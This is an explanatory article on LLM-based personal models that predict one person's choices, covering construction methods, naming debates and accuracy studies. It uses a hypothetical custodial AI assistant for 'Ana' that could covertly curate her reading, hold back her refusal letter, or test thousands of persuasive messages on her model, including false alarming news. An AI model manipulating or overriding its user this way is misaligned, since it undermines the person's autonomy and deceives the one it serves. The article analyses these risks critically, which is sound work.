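# Digital mind clones: AI models that predict a person's choices, and the risks to autonomy

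## What is a personal model, and what could a custodial AI do with one?

A personal model is an AI model built from one person's data to predict how that person would answer, choose or react. Market researchers use these models to forecast reactions to advertising, companies sell them as conversational stand-ins for living or dead people, and bioethicists have proposed using them to help determine what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Most current versions run on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. If the person is alive and able to choose, an AI system that looks after them could also consult a model of them, test messages on it, and act on what it learns.

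### How developers build one

Every personal model starts from a record of the person. In research, this is often a long survey. One widely used dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, collected over three waves. Researchers give a language model most of one person's answers and ask it to predict the ones they held back, which cover 88 questions from 17 tasks. The record can also include an interview. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes models that combine an interview transcript with demographic details and psychological scales, then react to advertising claims, mailers and video commercials. Outside research, the record is whatever data the person has generated, such as messages, purchases, location history and records of past choices.

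The simplest way to build a personal model is to put the person's record into the prompt, the text an LLM receives before it answers. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) includes an example. Its prompt contains a participant's profile, up to seven messages the participant has already rated, and an instruction to simulate that participant and rate a new message on a scale from "very poor" to "very good". The LLM itself does not change, so replacing the record turns the same system into a model of someone else.

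The arrangement of the record matters as well as its size. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tests a fixed scheme that sorts a respondent's answers into three profiles: who the person is and what they know, how they make choices, and what they value. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) starts from the target question. Its software identifies traits or habits that an answer might depend on, then searches the person's other answers for evidence of them.

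In fine-tuning, the developer trains a general-purpose LLM further on the person's own messages, emails or essays, so that its internal parameters shift towards that person's tone and preferences. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, explain how developers can combine this with retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant items in a store of the person's documents each time it responds. Other researchers fine-tune on data from many people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites Centaur, a version of the Llama 3.1 LLM trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. Centaur models people in general, though a developer could add one individual's history to such a model.

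A model made by any of these methods starts to go out of date immediately, because the person goes on living after the record stops. Continual updating is the remedy, but so far it is mostly an ambition. *Blocking the Reflection* describes a mental-health twin that would continuously take in all available data about a patient and predict the course of the illness, including the patient's response to an intervention. The article also lists large obstacles, from data quality to public trust.

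A personal model's output may be a survey answer, a rating, a chess move or a reply to an email, and it is always an approximation. *Synthetic Personalities* calls every such model lossy by design. Its goal is a model close enough to the person to be useful, which includes reproducing their characteristic gaps in knowledge and lapses of reasoning. Because a model can score well by guessing what most people would say, fidelity means how closely its answers match those the person would give, beyond what could be guessed from people like them. Fidelity is often low. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many LLMs stay near population averages even when they have the individual's own text.

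### Rival names

Writers have given personal models at least half a dozen names, most of which imply a theory of what such a model is. The boldest is "mindclone". In *Virtually Human* (2014), Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and lawyer, imagines a "mindfile", a database of someone's thoughts, memories and feelings, which software called "mindware" would one day make conscious. The result would be a second mind rather than a forecast about the first. But in Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015), she also asked whether such a being would have values and inner feelings or would be only a fancy puppet. The definition of a personal model doesn't raise this question, because a model can predict a choice without experiencing anything.

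Truby and Brown (2020), in *Human digital thought clones*, moved the idea from immortality to commerce. Their "digital thought clone" is "a replica of all known data and behaviour on a specific living person", according to the definition quoted in the newspaper Gulf Times. It records choices as the person makes them. The word "clone" overstates what a collection of data can be. But the two legal scholars, who wanted new law to restrain the practice, recognised early that a company could test strategies on the clone to find out what would change a customer's decision, and only then approach the customer. In their modest example, a seller predicts that a particular buyer will not compare prices, and charges that buyer more.

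"Mimetic model", a term from computer science, is the most exact of these terms. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an algorithm that learns from a specific individual's data in some domain and can simulate that individual in new situations. Such a model targets one person rather than an average, generates new behaviour, and responds to the situation it is given. A recommendation system also models its users, but only to predict which content they will like. A deepfake shows a real person doing something they never did, but the behaviour is fixed in advance. The clearest working examples of mimetic models come from chess, where the record of past play is complete and a moderate number of games is enough to train a model that captures an individual's style.

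McIlroy-Young and colleagues also distinguish four roles: the target whom the model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it. Much of the ethics depends on who fills each role, and one person can fill several, as when someone trains a model to answer their own email.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm prefer "digital duplicate", meaning a partial recreation of a real person that can do some things without anyone's direct control. Their term covers copies of a face or voice as well as of a way of thinking, and it suggests something that can take the original's place. Cristina Voinea, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp proposed "AI SIM", which Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026) expand as "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind" in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*. They reply that a single label is too static, and would place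 these systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), an attempt at international consensus, now treats "digital duplicates" and "AI simulations" as names for the same thing.

Some names for a personal model imply a conclusion about who has rights over it. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, describe the "AI twin" as an intimate extension of the individual, which leads easily to their view that the individual should own it. Binker Cosen (2026), in *Illusions of Control*, uses the term "digital replicas" and draws attention to the platform that hosts them, which may have the real control.

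### The quarrel over "digital twin"

"Digital twin" is the most common label and has drawn the most sustained criticism. Annoni and colleagues begin with the term's origin in engineering, where a digital twin needs a virtual representation of a physical system and a continuous stream of data about the system's current state. A car dashboard that updates from the car's sensors qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model does not, however precise it is. Engineers can also measure how well the twin matches the turbine or aircraft it represents, and nobody confuses the two.

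Annoni and colleagues then offer three readings of what the word could mean for a human being, each more demanding than the last. On the behaviourist reading, the system need only produce outputs that people who know the person would accept as the person's own. The representational reading also requires access to the memories and experiences that make up the person's outlook, and consistent conduct across work, friendship and family. The phenomenal reading adds conscious experience resembling the person's. Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems meet none of these standards.

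Their case is strong against the two more demanding readings and against the marketing they quote, such as the promise by the company Eternos that a customer's "essence" will live on. It is weaker against the behaviourist reading. The main evidence there is one experiment, published in 2024, in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked both the model and Dennett ten questions. Experts and readers of a philosophy blog could tell the answers apart more often than chance. The experiment tested only one subject and one specialised kind of writing, and its LLM is old by the standards of late 2026.

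Two of their arguments matter more here than the verdict on the word. The first is that people change while a trained LLM stays the same, so the model may represent someone the person no longer is. The second is that a model can be right about a person without drawing on that person's own reasons. For example, a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit might infer that he enjoyed photography from the fact that many people of his background do. The prediction is correct, but it isn't based on Parfit's own trips to Venice with a camera. An assistant that relied on it would be mistaking knowledge of a type of person for knowledge of Parfit.

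Critics of the term "digital twin" disagree about whether it says too little or too much. As Annoni and colleagues report, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp object that a twin is a separate individual, so the term understates how closely these systems aim at one particular mind. Annoni and colleagues think it overstates what the systems achieve, and they have the same objection to "AI SIM". They view "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" more favorably. But deflationary names also carry a risk, because a model can be useful without capturing a person's essence. A seller who wants to know whether a customer will compare prices may need only a crude model that is right slightly more often than a guess.

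### Products and research systems in late 2026

Commercial products tend to be for remembrance or customer service. At the start of 2026, Annoni and colleagues listed Eternos, HereAfter AI, StoryFile and You, Only Virtual as sellers of systems that let people talk to a simulation of someone who has died. Tavus offered replicas, built from emails and social media, for customer service, therapy and companionship.

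Research systems are more varied than the survey and advertising models. Golovianko, Gryshko and colleagues (2023) built the Pi-Mind agent, a "cognitive clone" that acts as a person's autonomous representative. Some of the most developed proposals come from medicine. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends using personal models to infer which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. *Scientists propose cognitive "digital twins" to monitor and protect mental health* (Dunabeitia, 2025) describes a model that would use a live feed of data to monitor and protect a person's mental health. This last proposal comes closest to giving a personal model to a guardian.

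### Four uses in the hands of a custodial AI

"Custodial AI" here means an AI system charged with looking after a person's interests and able to act for them or on their surroundings. The term has no settled use in the literature. An assistant that reads and sends someone's mail, manages their calendar and selects their news would qualify if its task were to serve that person's good and not just carry out instructions. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' scheme, such an assistant is the operator of the model. Their own examples of operators are mostly human, such as a chess player preparing for an opponent or a job candidate rehearsing with a model of the interviewer. The assistant has more chances to use its model than the candidate, who has only one interview, because it deals with the person it models all day.

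A custodial AI could use the model to predict, advise, influence or override. Predicting means only forecasting, for example, that the person will dislike a flight or regret a purchase. Advising means telling the person the forecast and leaving the decision to them. In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a similar use, in which simulations of how a life might unfold under different conditions would help people face decisions that could change them profoundly. They concede that such simulations may not be feasible. Influencing means using the forecast to shape what the person will choose, through the wording, timing or selection of what reaches them. Overriding means acting on the forecast against the person's stated decision.

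The same prediction can serve all four uses, so inspecting the model alone will not reveal which one is under way. Honest advice also becomes harder to classify if the assistant first tried twenty phrasings on the model and picked the one most likely to persuade the person. But deciding for an unconscious patient is not overriding in this sense, because the patient has no present decision to set aside.

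### Three strands of autonomy

Each use affects autonomy differently. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons, with real options and without subjection to another's will. Philosophers have developed the parts of this definition separately. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to step back from one's desires and either endorse them or try to change them. On his account, a choice made without any interference can still fall short of autonomy if it comes from a motive the chooser has never been able to examine.

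Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), added that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat and sleep but little else. The man makes choices all day, but his options are too limited for his life to be autonomous.

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the central evil is domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes for years, but he is still unfree because the master could stop him at any time.

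### The case of Ana

A hypothetical case combines the uses and the strands. Ana, a competent adult, has been offered a job abroad. She has thought it over, wants to decline, and has written a refusal letter. Her AI assistant handles her correspondence and chooses much of what she reads. It also runs a personal model built from years of her messages, purchases and decisions. The model predicts that if she took the job, she would later be glad she did.

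The assistant could tell her so. Ana would then have one more consideration to weigh, and could ask what the prediction is based on. The assistant could instead say nothing and show her more articles about people who flourished after moving and fewer about loneliness in a new city. She would still make the decision, but partly on grounds that someone else chose for their effect on her. Or it could hold back her letter after she has decided to refuse, so that the employer never receives it.

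Even if the prediction is correct, Ana might be just as glad, years later, to have stayed, because people adapt to what happens to them. The move might also change what she cares about, in which case her later gladness would reflect values she does not hold now. And even if the assistant does nothing and the letter goes out on time, Pettit's worry remains, since the letter went out only because the assistant did not use its power to stop it.

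## How well can a model predict one person's choices?

Ana's assistant predicted that she would later be glad to have taken the job. Published results seem to conflict on how accurate such predictions can be. Some researchers report that personal models come within 15% of a person's own consistency, while others find them hardly better than an LLM with no information about the person. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure accuracy.

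### What counts as accurate

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match every one. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Suppose a person takes a survey twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80% of the questions. A model that matches 68% of their answers scores 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85.

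Guessing can score well above 0 on this scale, and a model can score above 1, so 0.85 doesn't mean 85% of the way to complete knowledge of the person. On yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin would match half of the answers. If the person repeats 80% of their own answers, that gives a score of about 0.63 (0.50 ÷ 0.80). Someone who gives their usual answer 89% of the time, with random lapses, will agree with themselves on about 80% of questions across two sittings. A model that always gave the usual answer would match 89% of their answers and score about 1.1 (0.89 ÷ 0.80).

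Researchers often give partial credit for predicted ratings on a scale. They take the distance between the predicted and the real answer, divide it by the range of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. Predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Safe guesses can score well on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that guesses 0.5 for everyone will miss by 0.25 on average and score 0.75 without using any information about anyone.

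Correlation across people is a better test of whether a model captures an individual. For a single question, it measures whether the people the model predicted would give higher answers actually did, so a model gets no credit for guessing the same number for everyone. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between accuracy and correlation with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that uses only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model with more data might predict 3 and 5. Both models are one point off for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Correlation captures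 that improvement, but it ignores errors that affect everyone equally, such as the second model's predictions both being one point too high.

Some studies instead calculate a correlation across one person's answers to many questions. That correlation can be high even when the model has no information about the person, because people answer many questions alike. For example, nearly everyone would rate a holiday above dental surgery.

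### The favourable results

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality inventory, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers built a model of each person by putting the interview transcript into an LLM's prompt.

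*Synthetic Personalities* gives the study's earlier normalised accuracies on the General Social Survey as 0.74 with demographics alone, 0.83 with the interview, and 0.86 with the interview and survey answers. The researchers have since rerun the study with a much newer LLM, Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions, the model matched 60.4% of participants' answers with demographics alone, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview and survey answers. Participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, and dividing by that figure gives normalised accuracies of about 0.76, 0.87 and 0.92.

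Predicting the most common answer in the sample for everyone would match 59.3% of answers. Using demographics improved on this by about one percentage point, and using the full record improved on it by more than 13. This is good evidence that the model used information specific to each person.

Part of the model's accuracy probably came from interview material that was close to the survey questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but a transcript still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no workplace supervisor. Using such information is legitimate, since a personal model is supposed to draw on what the person has disclosed. Discarding 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to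 67.1%.

The improvement did not carry over to the economic games, in which participants divided money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model was off by an average of 0.29 with the full record and 0.27 with only demographics. Guessing the sample's average choice would have been off by 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. This is disappointing for a custodial AI, because its work is closer to choices with something at stake than to survey attitudes. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it, though the study's design and data collection came before the company.

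*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used surveys without interviews. Participants spent almost two and a half hours answering questions, and in a fourth wave they repeated the 88 questions that the researchers had held back from the models. Most of these came from classic experiments on judgement and decision-making, and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a given product at a given price. Models running on GPT-4.1-mini predicted the answers with about 72% accuracy. The participants' own consistency was about 82%, so normalised accuracy was about 88%.

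Random guessing scored 59% on the same questions, or 0.72 after the same division, so the gap between guessing and the person's own consistency is smaller than readers might assume from the headline figure. The researchers also tried other LLMs, other prompt formats and a fine-tuned version, which scored between 68% and 72%. They did not compare the models with ones built from demographics alone.

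The third favourable result uses data collected for other purposes. *Synthetic Personalities* built models of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, which is high for this field. The panel asks about work, family, household equipment and the use of time. Answers on these subjects constrain one another, so many of them are probably easier to predict than a reaction to something new.

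### The Funhouse Mirrors study

In a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 further studies of their reactions to something new, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each participant's model had that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and it answered the new questions in the same form as the person.

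The LLM's average accuracy was 0.748 with the full record and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With no personal data it scored 0.734, while random answers scored 0.629. The LLM therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of its improvement over random answers without any information about the person.

The personal data looks somewhat more useful when measured by correlation across people. The correlation averaged 0.197 with the full record, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no personal data. (The last figure is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.) The full record did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between them. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

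They then identified five distortions in the errors. One is "insufficient individuation", which means that models of different people are too alike. Predictions varied less than the real answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the predictions of a model with someone's full record were closer to the LLM's impersonal answers than to that person's own. The models also relied on stereotypes, in that their predictions were even closer to those made from demographics alone. Another distortion is "representation bias", which means that accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

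The remaining distortions push answers in a particular direction. Ideological bias made the models' answers show more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. The models' answers also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An assistant that used such a model might wrongly predict that a wary user was comfortable with automated decisions because of the LLM's bias.

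Hyper-rationality means that the models' answers showed more knowledge and fewer mistakes than those of the people they represented. Toubia and colleagues had earlier asked participants about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their models did. Results from famous experiments are harder to interpret because an LLM's training data may describe the expected result. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the models reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new one.

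### Why the results differ

The main results look like this when the baselines stand beside them.

| Test | No personal data | Demographics only | Full record | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: 150 survey questions, exact matches | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues: 17 tasks, partial credit | 59.2% (random guess) | not tested | 71.7% | 81.7% |
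| Peng and colleagues: new outcomes, partial credit | 73.4% (LLM alone) | 74.6% | 74.8% | not reported |

Twin-2K-500 and the Funhouse Mirrors study reached opposite conclusions using the same people and much the same method. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) trace the difference to the scoring. They compared LLM predictions from four public datasets, including these two, with a simple baseline that predicts the other participants' average answer to each question. The baseline beat the LLM in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. In their reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the baseline reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, while the personal models reached 89.0%. A normalised accuracy of around 0.9 is therefore possible with no information about the individual.

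This rival relies on other people's answers to the same question. A custodial AI would lack that advantage, because nobody else has been asked whether to accept Ana's job. An LLM can estimate what most people would say to a new question, which is useful, though it isn't knowledge of Ana.

The scoring doesn't fully explain the results, because Park and colleagues' best model was much more accurate than guessing the most common answer. They also repeated some of the Funhouse Mirrors tests on their own data. When their models had only demographics, their answers matched an impersonal model's 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the impersonal model's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The result of the stereotyping test also reversed, and the gaps in accuracy between income and education groups shrank, but the models were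 still hyper-rational in the economic games.

The type of question probably explains much of the remaining difference. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family, politics and confidence in institutions, topics that people also discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives. Many of the Funhouse Mirrors questions were about new material that had little to do with the record. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The models captured far more of what was particular to each person on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 others, although people's answers were about equally stable on both sets.

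It would be convenient for defenders of personal models if the rest were noise that no model could predict. Ahn and colleagues tested this by using the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to divide each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's leaning on this question + noise

People can differ from the average through a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions, or through specific leanings, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Specific leanings made up 54.8% of the variation in how people departed from the average, general tendencies 6.4% and noise 38.8%, so people were mostly consistent. The models recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the specific leanings. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%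 of the specific leanings.

The small personal signal is real, since it almost vanished when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Funhouse Mirrors predictions to other participants. But an assistant most needs to predict a person's specific leanings. Knowing that Ana is generally agreeable helps little in predicting whether she wants a particular job in a particular city.

The two remaining explanations are that the record may lack the relevant information or that the LLM may fail to use it, and both seem partly right. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records, along with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29, which suggests that the surveys contained limited information about the new outcomes. Ahn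 and colleagues' own statistical model, trained in a similar way, explained 9.0% of people's departures from the average in the Funhouse Mirrors data, against 4.4% for the LLM. In Twin-2K-500 the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. The statistical models had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the target questions, but the comparison shows that the records contained more information than the LLMs extracted.

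### Stronger models, better records and further training

Most of the Funhouse Mirrors results come from GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best overall, with a correlation of 0.232. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the studies discussed here tests a newer one on the 164 outcomes.

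Newer models have had mixed results elsewhere. Park and colleagues' normalised accuracy with the full record rose from 0.86 to about 0.92 in the version that uses Claude Opus 5.5, though the two versions may not score exactly the same questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran the Twin-2K-500 tasks on six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, which was no real improvement on the original study. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers were much higher, as expected if the models had learned the general pattern. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, while the other models reproduced between five and seven, so some of the hyper-rationality may depend on the choice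 of model.

Selecting the right evidence can matter more than using a larger model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* tested this on the purchase questions in Twin-2K-500. Its software reduced each person's long survey history to evidence from seven questions about restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, with a rule for when each should count. For 30 new people and 20 new products, accuracy rose from about 0.57 to 0.62 against one set of answers, and from 0.56 to 0.63 when the same people answered again. Larger models that received the whole history did no better than the small model with the selected evidence. The sample was small, and accuracy remained below the 85% rate at which participants repeated their own choices. Similarly, Zhang and Ma found that the answers most relevant to personality predicted responses to personality questionnaires nearly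 as well as the full set did.

A more ambitious remedy is to start from an LLM trained on human behaviour, such as Centaur. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, Centaur's predictions extended to new participants and new tasks. In the Funhouse Mirrors study, however, it was a worse base for personal models than GPT. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be due to the older Llama model it is built on, the format of their prompts, or the unfamiliar questions. *Synthetic Personalities* also reports that Centaur's developers later found that training a raw LLM to be a chatbot makes it behave less like humans.

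Fine-tuning can also make a model's predictions more varied without better capturing individual differences. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. When Ahn and colleagues rescored the results, they found that the spread of the model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less of what was specific to each person because much of the variety was assigned to the wrong people. Park and colleagues had more success with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey after training on other participants' records and answers to the same questions. It reached 62.2% with demographics in place of the records.

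A custodial AI would probably have few surveys and a lot of ordinary writing to work with. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that Facebook Likes could predict private traits, and by 2015 researchers had reported that such predictions could match people's own personality ratings better than their friends' judgements did. Those systems estimated a few broad traits and could not answer new questions as the person would.

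*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether LLMs could use a person's Facebook posts to predict their answers to a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral each read a user's posts and answered as that user. Reading the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the errors. Errors were generally larger for people with very high or very low scores. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's trait scores directly, it could produce suitable answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that, at least for GPT-4, the difficulty lay largely in inferring the traits from the posts. These are older LLMs, and a newer one might infer more from the same posts.

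Records of behaviour may be more informative than what people write about themselves. Park and colleagues cite work in which a model with a log of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, predicted their later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Confidence is well calibrated when, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time. For an assistant, calibration could matter as much as raw accuracy, because it would let the assistant tell the user whether a prediction is a strong forecast or a guess.

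Time is a further obstacle. Zhang and Ma used surveys taken at different points in the COVID-19 pandemic and told the models the date and what was happening. The models usually recognised the information, but it hardly made their predictions more accurate. The main tests of individual prediction also cover short periods. Park and colleagues' surveys were two weeks apart, and the Twin-2K-500 record and the Funhouse Mirrors studies were a few months apart, whereas Ana's assistant was forecasting how she would feel years after a move.

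## What can be learned by experimenting on the model instead of the person?

Ana's assistant can forecast how she would feel after a move by asking her personal model one question. It could also test thousands of different messages or arrangements on the same model and look for the one most likely to change her mind. A trial like this, run on the model instead of the person, is a simulated experiment.

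### The procedure

Suppose the assistant wants Ana to reconsider her refusal. It could proceed in six steps.

1. Fix an outcome, such as the probability that Ana asks the employer for another week to decide.
2. Generate candidates. These may be messages that differ in argument, tone or timing, or arrangements such as the order of articles in her news feed.
3. Run each candidate on the model, along with a version in which nothing changes. The difference between the two forecasts is the candidate's predicted effect.
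4. Pick the candidate with the highest predicted effect, perhaps after drafting and testing variations on the most promising ones.
5. Apply it to Ana.
6. Add her reaction to the record, so that the next round starts from an updated model.

An assistant that tests messages on a model of a person could choose a different message depending on whether it measures approval or action. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve simulated studies for companies, which used constructed customer profiles rather than models of particular people. In one, on subscription prices, about 98% of the simulated customers considered a cheaper introductory offer a good deal, but only about 51% would have subscribed.

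The candidates also have to differ in only one respect for the assistant to identify what made the difference. To test framing, Zhu and colleagues would change the framing but keep the facts, question order and response scales the same.

### Trials the person never sees

Companies have long compared messages by showing each one to a different random group of customers, a method called A/B testing. Testing on real customers is slow, and an untested design can annoy them. One company in Zhu and colleagues' collection wanted to know how clients would react to revised contract terms, but didn't want to risk losing clients by testing the wording on them.

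Experiments on a single person are even more limited. Ana can read a message for the first time only once, and she reads every later message having already seen that one. Her model starts every run from the same record, so the assistant could test a thousand messages on it overnight and then choose one to show her.

Some of these trials would be cruel or dishonest if the assistant performed them on Ana. For example, it could simulate her response to a false report that her employer was about to dismiss her, or to news that a parent had fallen ill. If the model has no experiences, the trial itself hurts nobody, but whether Ana should have to consent is a separate question.

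Other experiments would be impossible on a living person. To test an in-car assistant, Zhu and colleagues paired each of 50 simulated drivers with a counterpart who had the same background and travel priorities but volunteered their preferences instead of waiting to be asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant satisfied drivers' preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often if they volunteered them, depending on which LLM played the driver. Ana's assistant could likewise simulate an Ana who did not fear loneliness and check whether she still turned down the job.

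These experiments are also becoming easier to run. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a service that lets a researcher upload a questionnaire, select a sample of personal models and download the simulated answers ready for analysis.

Simulation is most attractive when a trial on the person would be harmful or impossible, but in those cases nobody can check the result against the person. Zhu and colleagues offer their findings only as hypotheses for later tests on people.

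### Predicting an answer and predicting an effect

The effect of a message on Ana is the difference between how she responds to it and how she would have responded without it, or to another message. A model can predict her answers well and still get that difference wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she will ask for more time, whichever of two messages she reads. A model that forecasts 29% for the first message and 33% for the second is never more than three points off, but it wrongly predicts that the second makes her more likely to ask. A model that forecasts 50% for both is 20 points off, but it correctly predicts that the choice of message makes no difference.

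Researchers can observe each person's response under only one of two conditions, so they assign people to conditions at random and compare the averages. With a model, they can obtain both responses. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) did this for two experiments from the Funhouse Mirrors study, with 600 participants each, that compared opt-in and opt-out arrangements for organ donation and green energy. GPT-5.4 received each participant's full profile and estimated the probability of the behaviour under both arrangements. Even with both responses for every participant, the estimated average effects, −0.28 for organ donation and −0.20 for green energy, showed "substantial bias" compared with the real experiments.

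Changing the prompt can change more than the researcher intended. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, cites earlier work showing that a prompt meant to vary one treatment can also shift unstated parts of the scenario. If the assistant tells Ana's model that the employer has raised the salary, the LLM's output may also reflect a more senior post or a more expensive city, since higher salaries tend to appear alongside these in text. The real Ana already knows the post and the city, so for her only the salary would have changed.

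### When simulated responses can stand in for human ones

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test than whether a personal model resembles the person in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They define statistical substitutability as how much a personal model's predictions reduce the human measurement needed for a valid estimate of a specified human quantity. The same models might pass for one quantity and fail for another.

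The test relies on an existing method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a large set of predictions with a smaller set of real answers. In its simplest form:

estimate = average prediction for many people + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people actually measured

The second term removes any error that the predictions share. If the models overshoot by five points on average, it subtracts five points. But the combined estimate is more precise than the human data alone only if the predictions track which people answer higher or lower than others.

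For an experiment with two conditions, Wang and colleagues subtract the average of each condition from the human and the simulated answers, then correlate what is left. This correlation measures how well the simulated answers track differences between people in the same condition. The average effect can't measure this, because it would stay the same if someone randomly shuffled the simulated answers among the people in each condition. The square of the correlation is roughly the largest share of statistical uncertainty that the predictions could remove, even with an unlimited supply of them.

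Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 classic experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. Five of them show that the two kinds of success are only loosely connected. An effect here is the difference between conditions divided by the spread of answers within each condition.

| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on models | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (same outcomes, described differently) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
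| Anchoring (an irrelevant number before an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Myside bias (leniency towards one's own side) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance (shares outweighing absolute numbers) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

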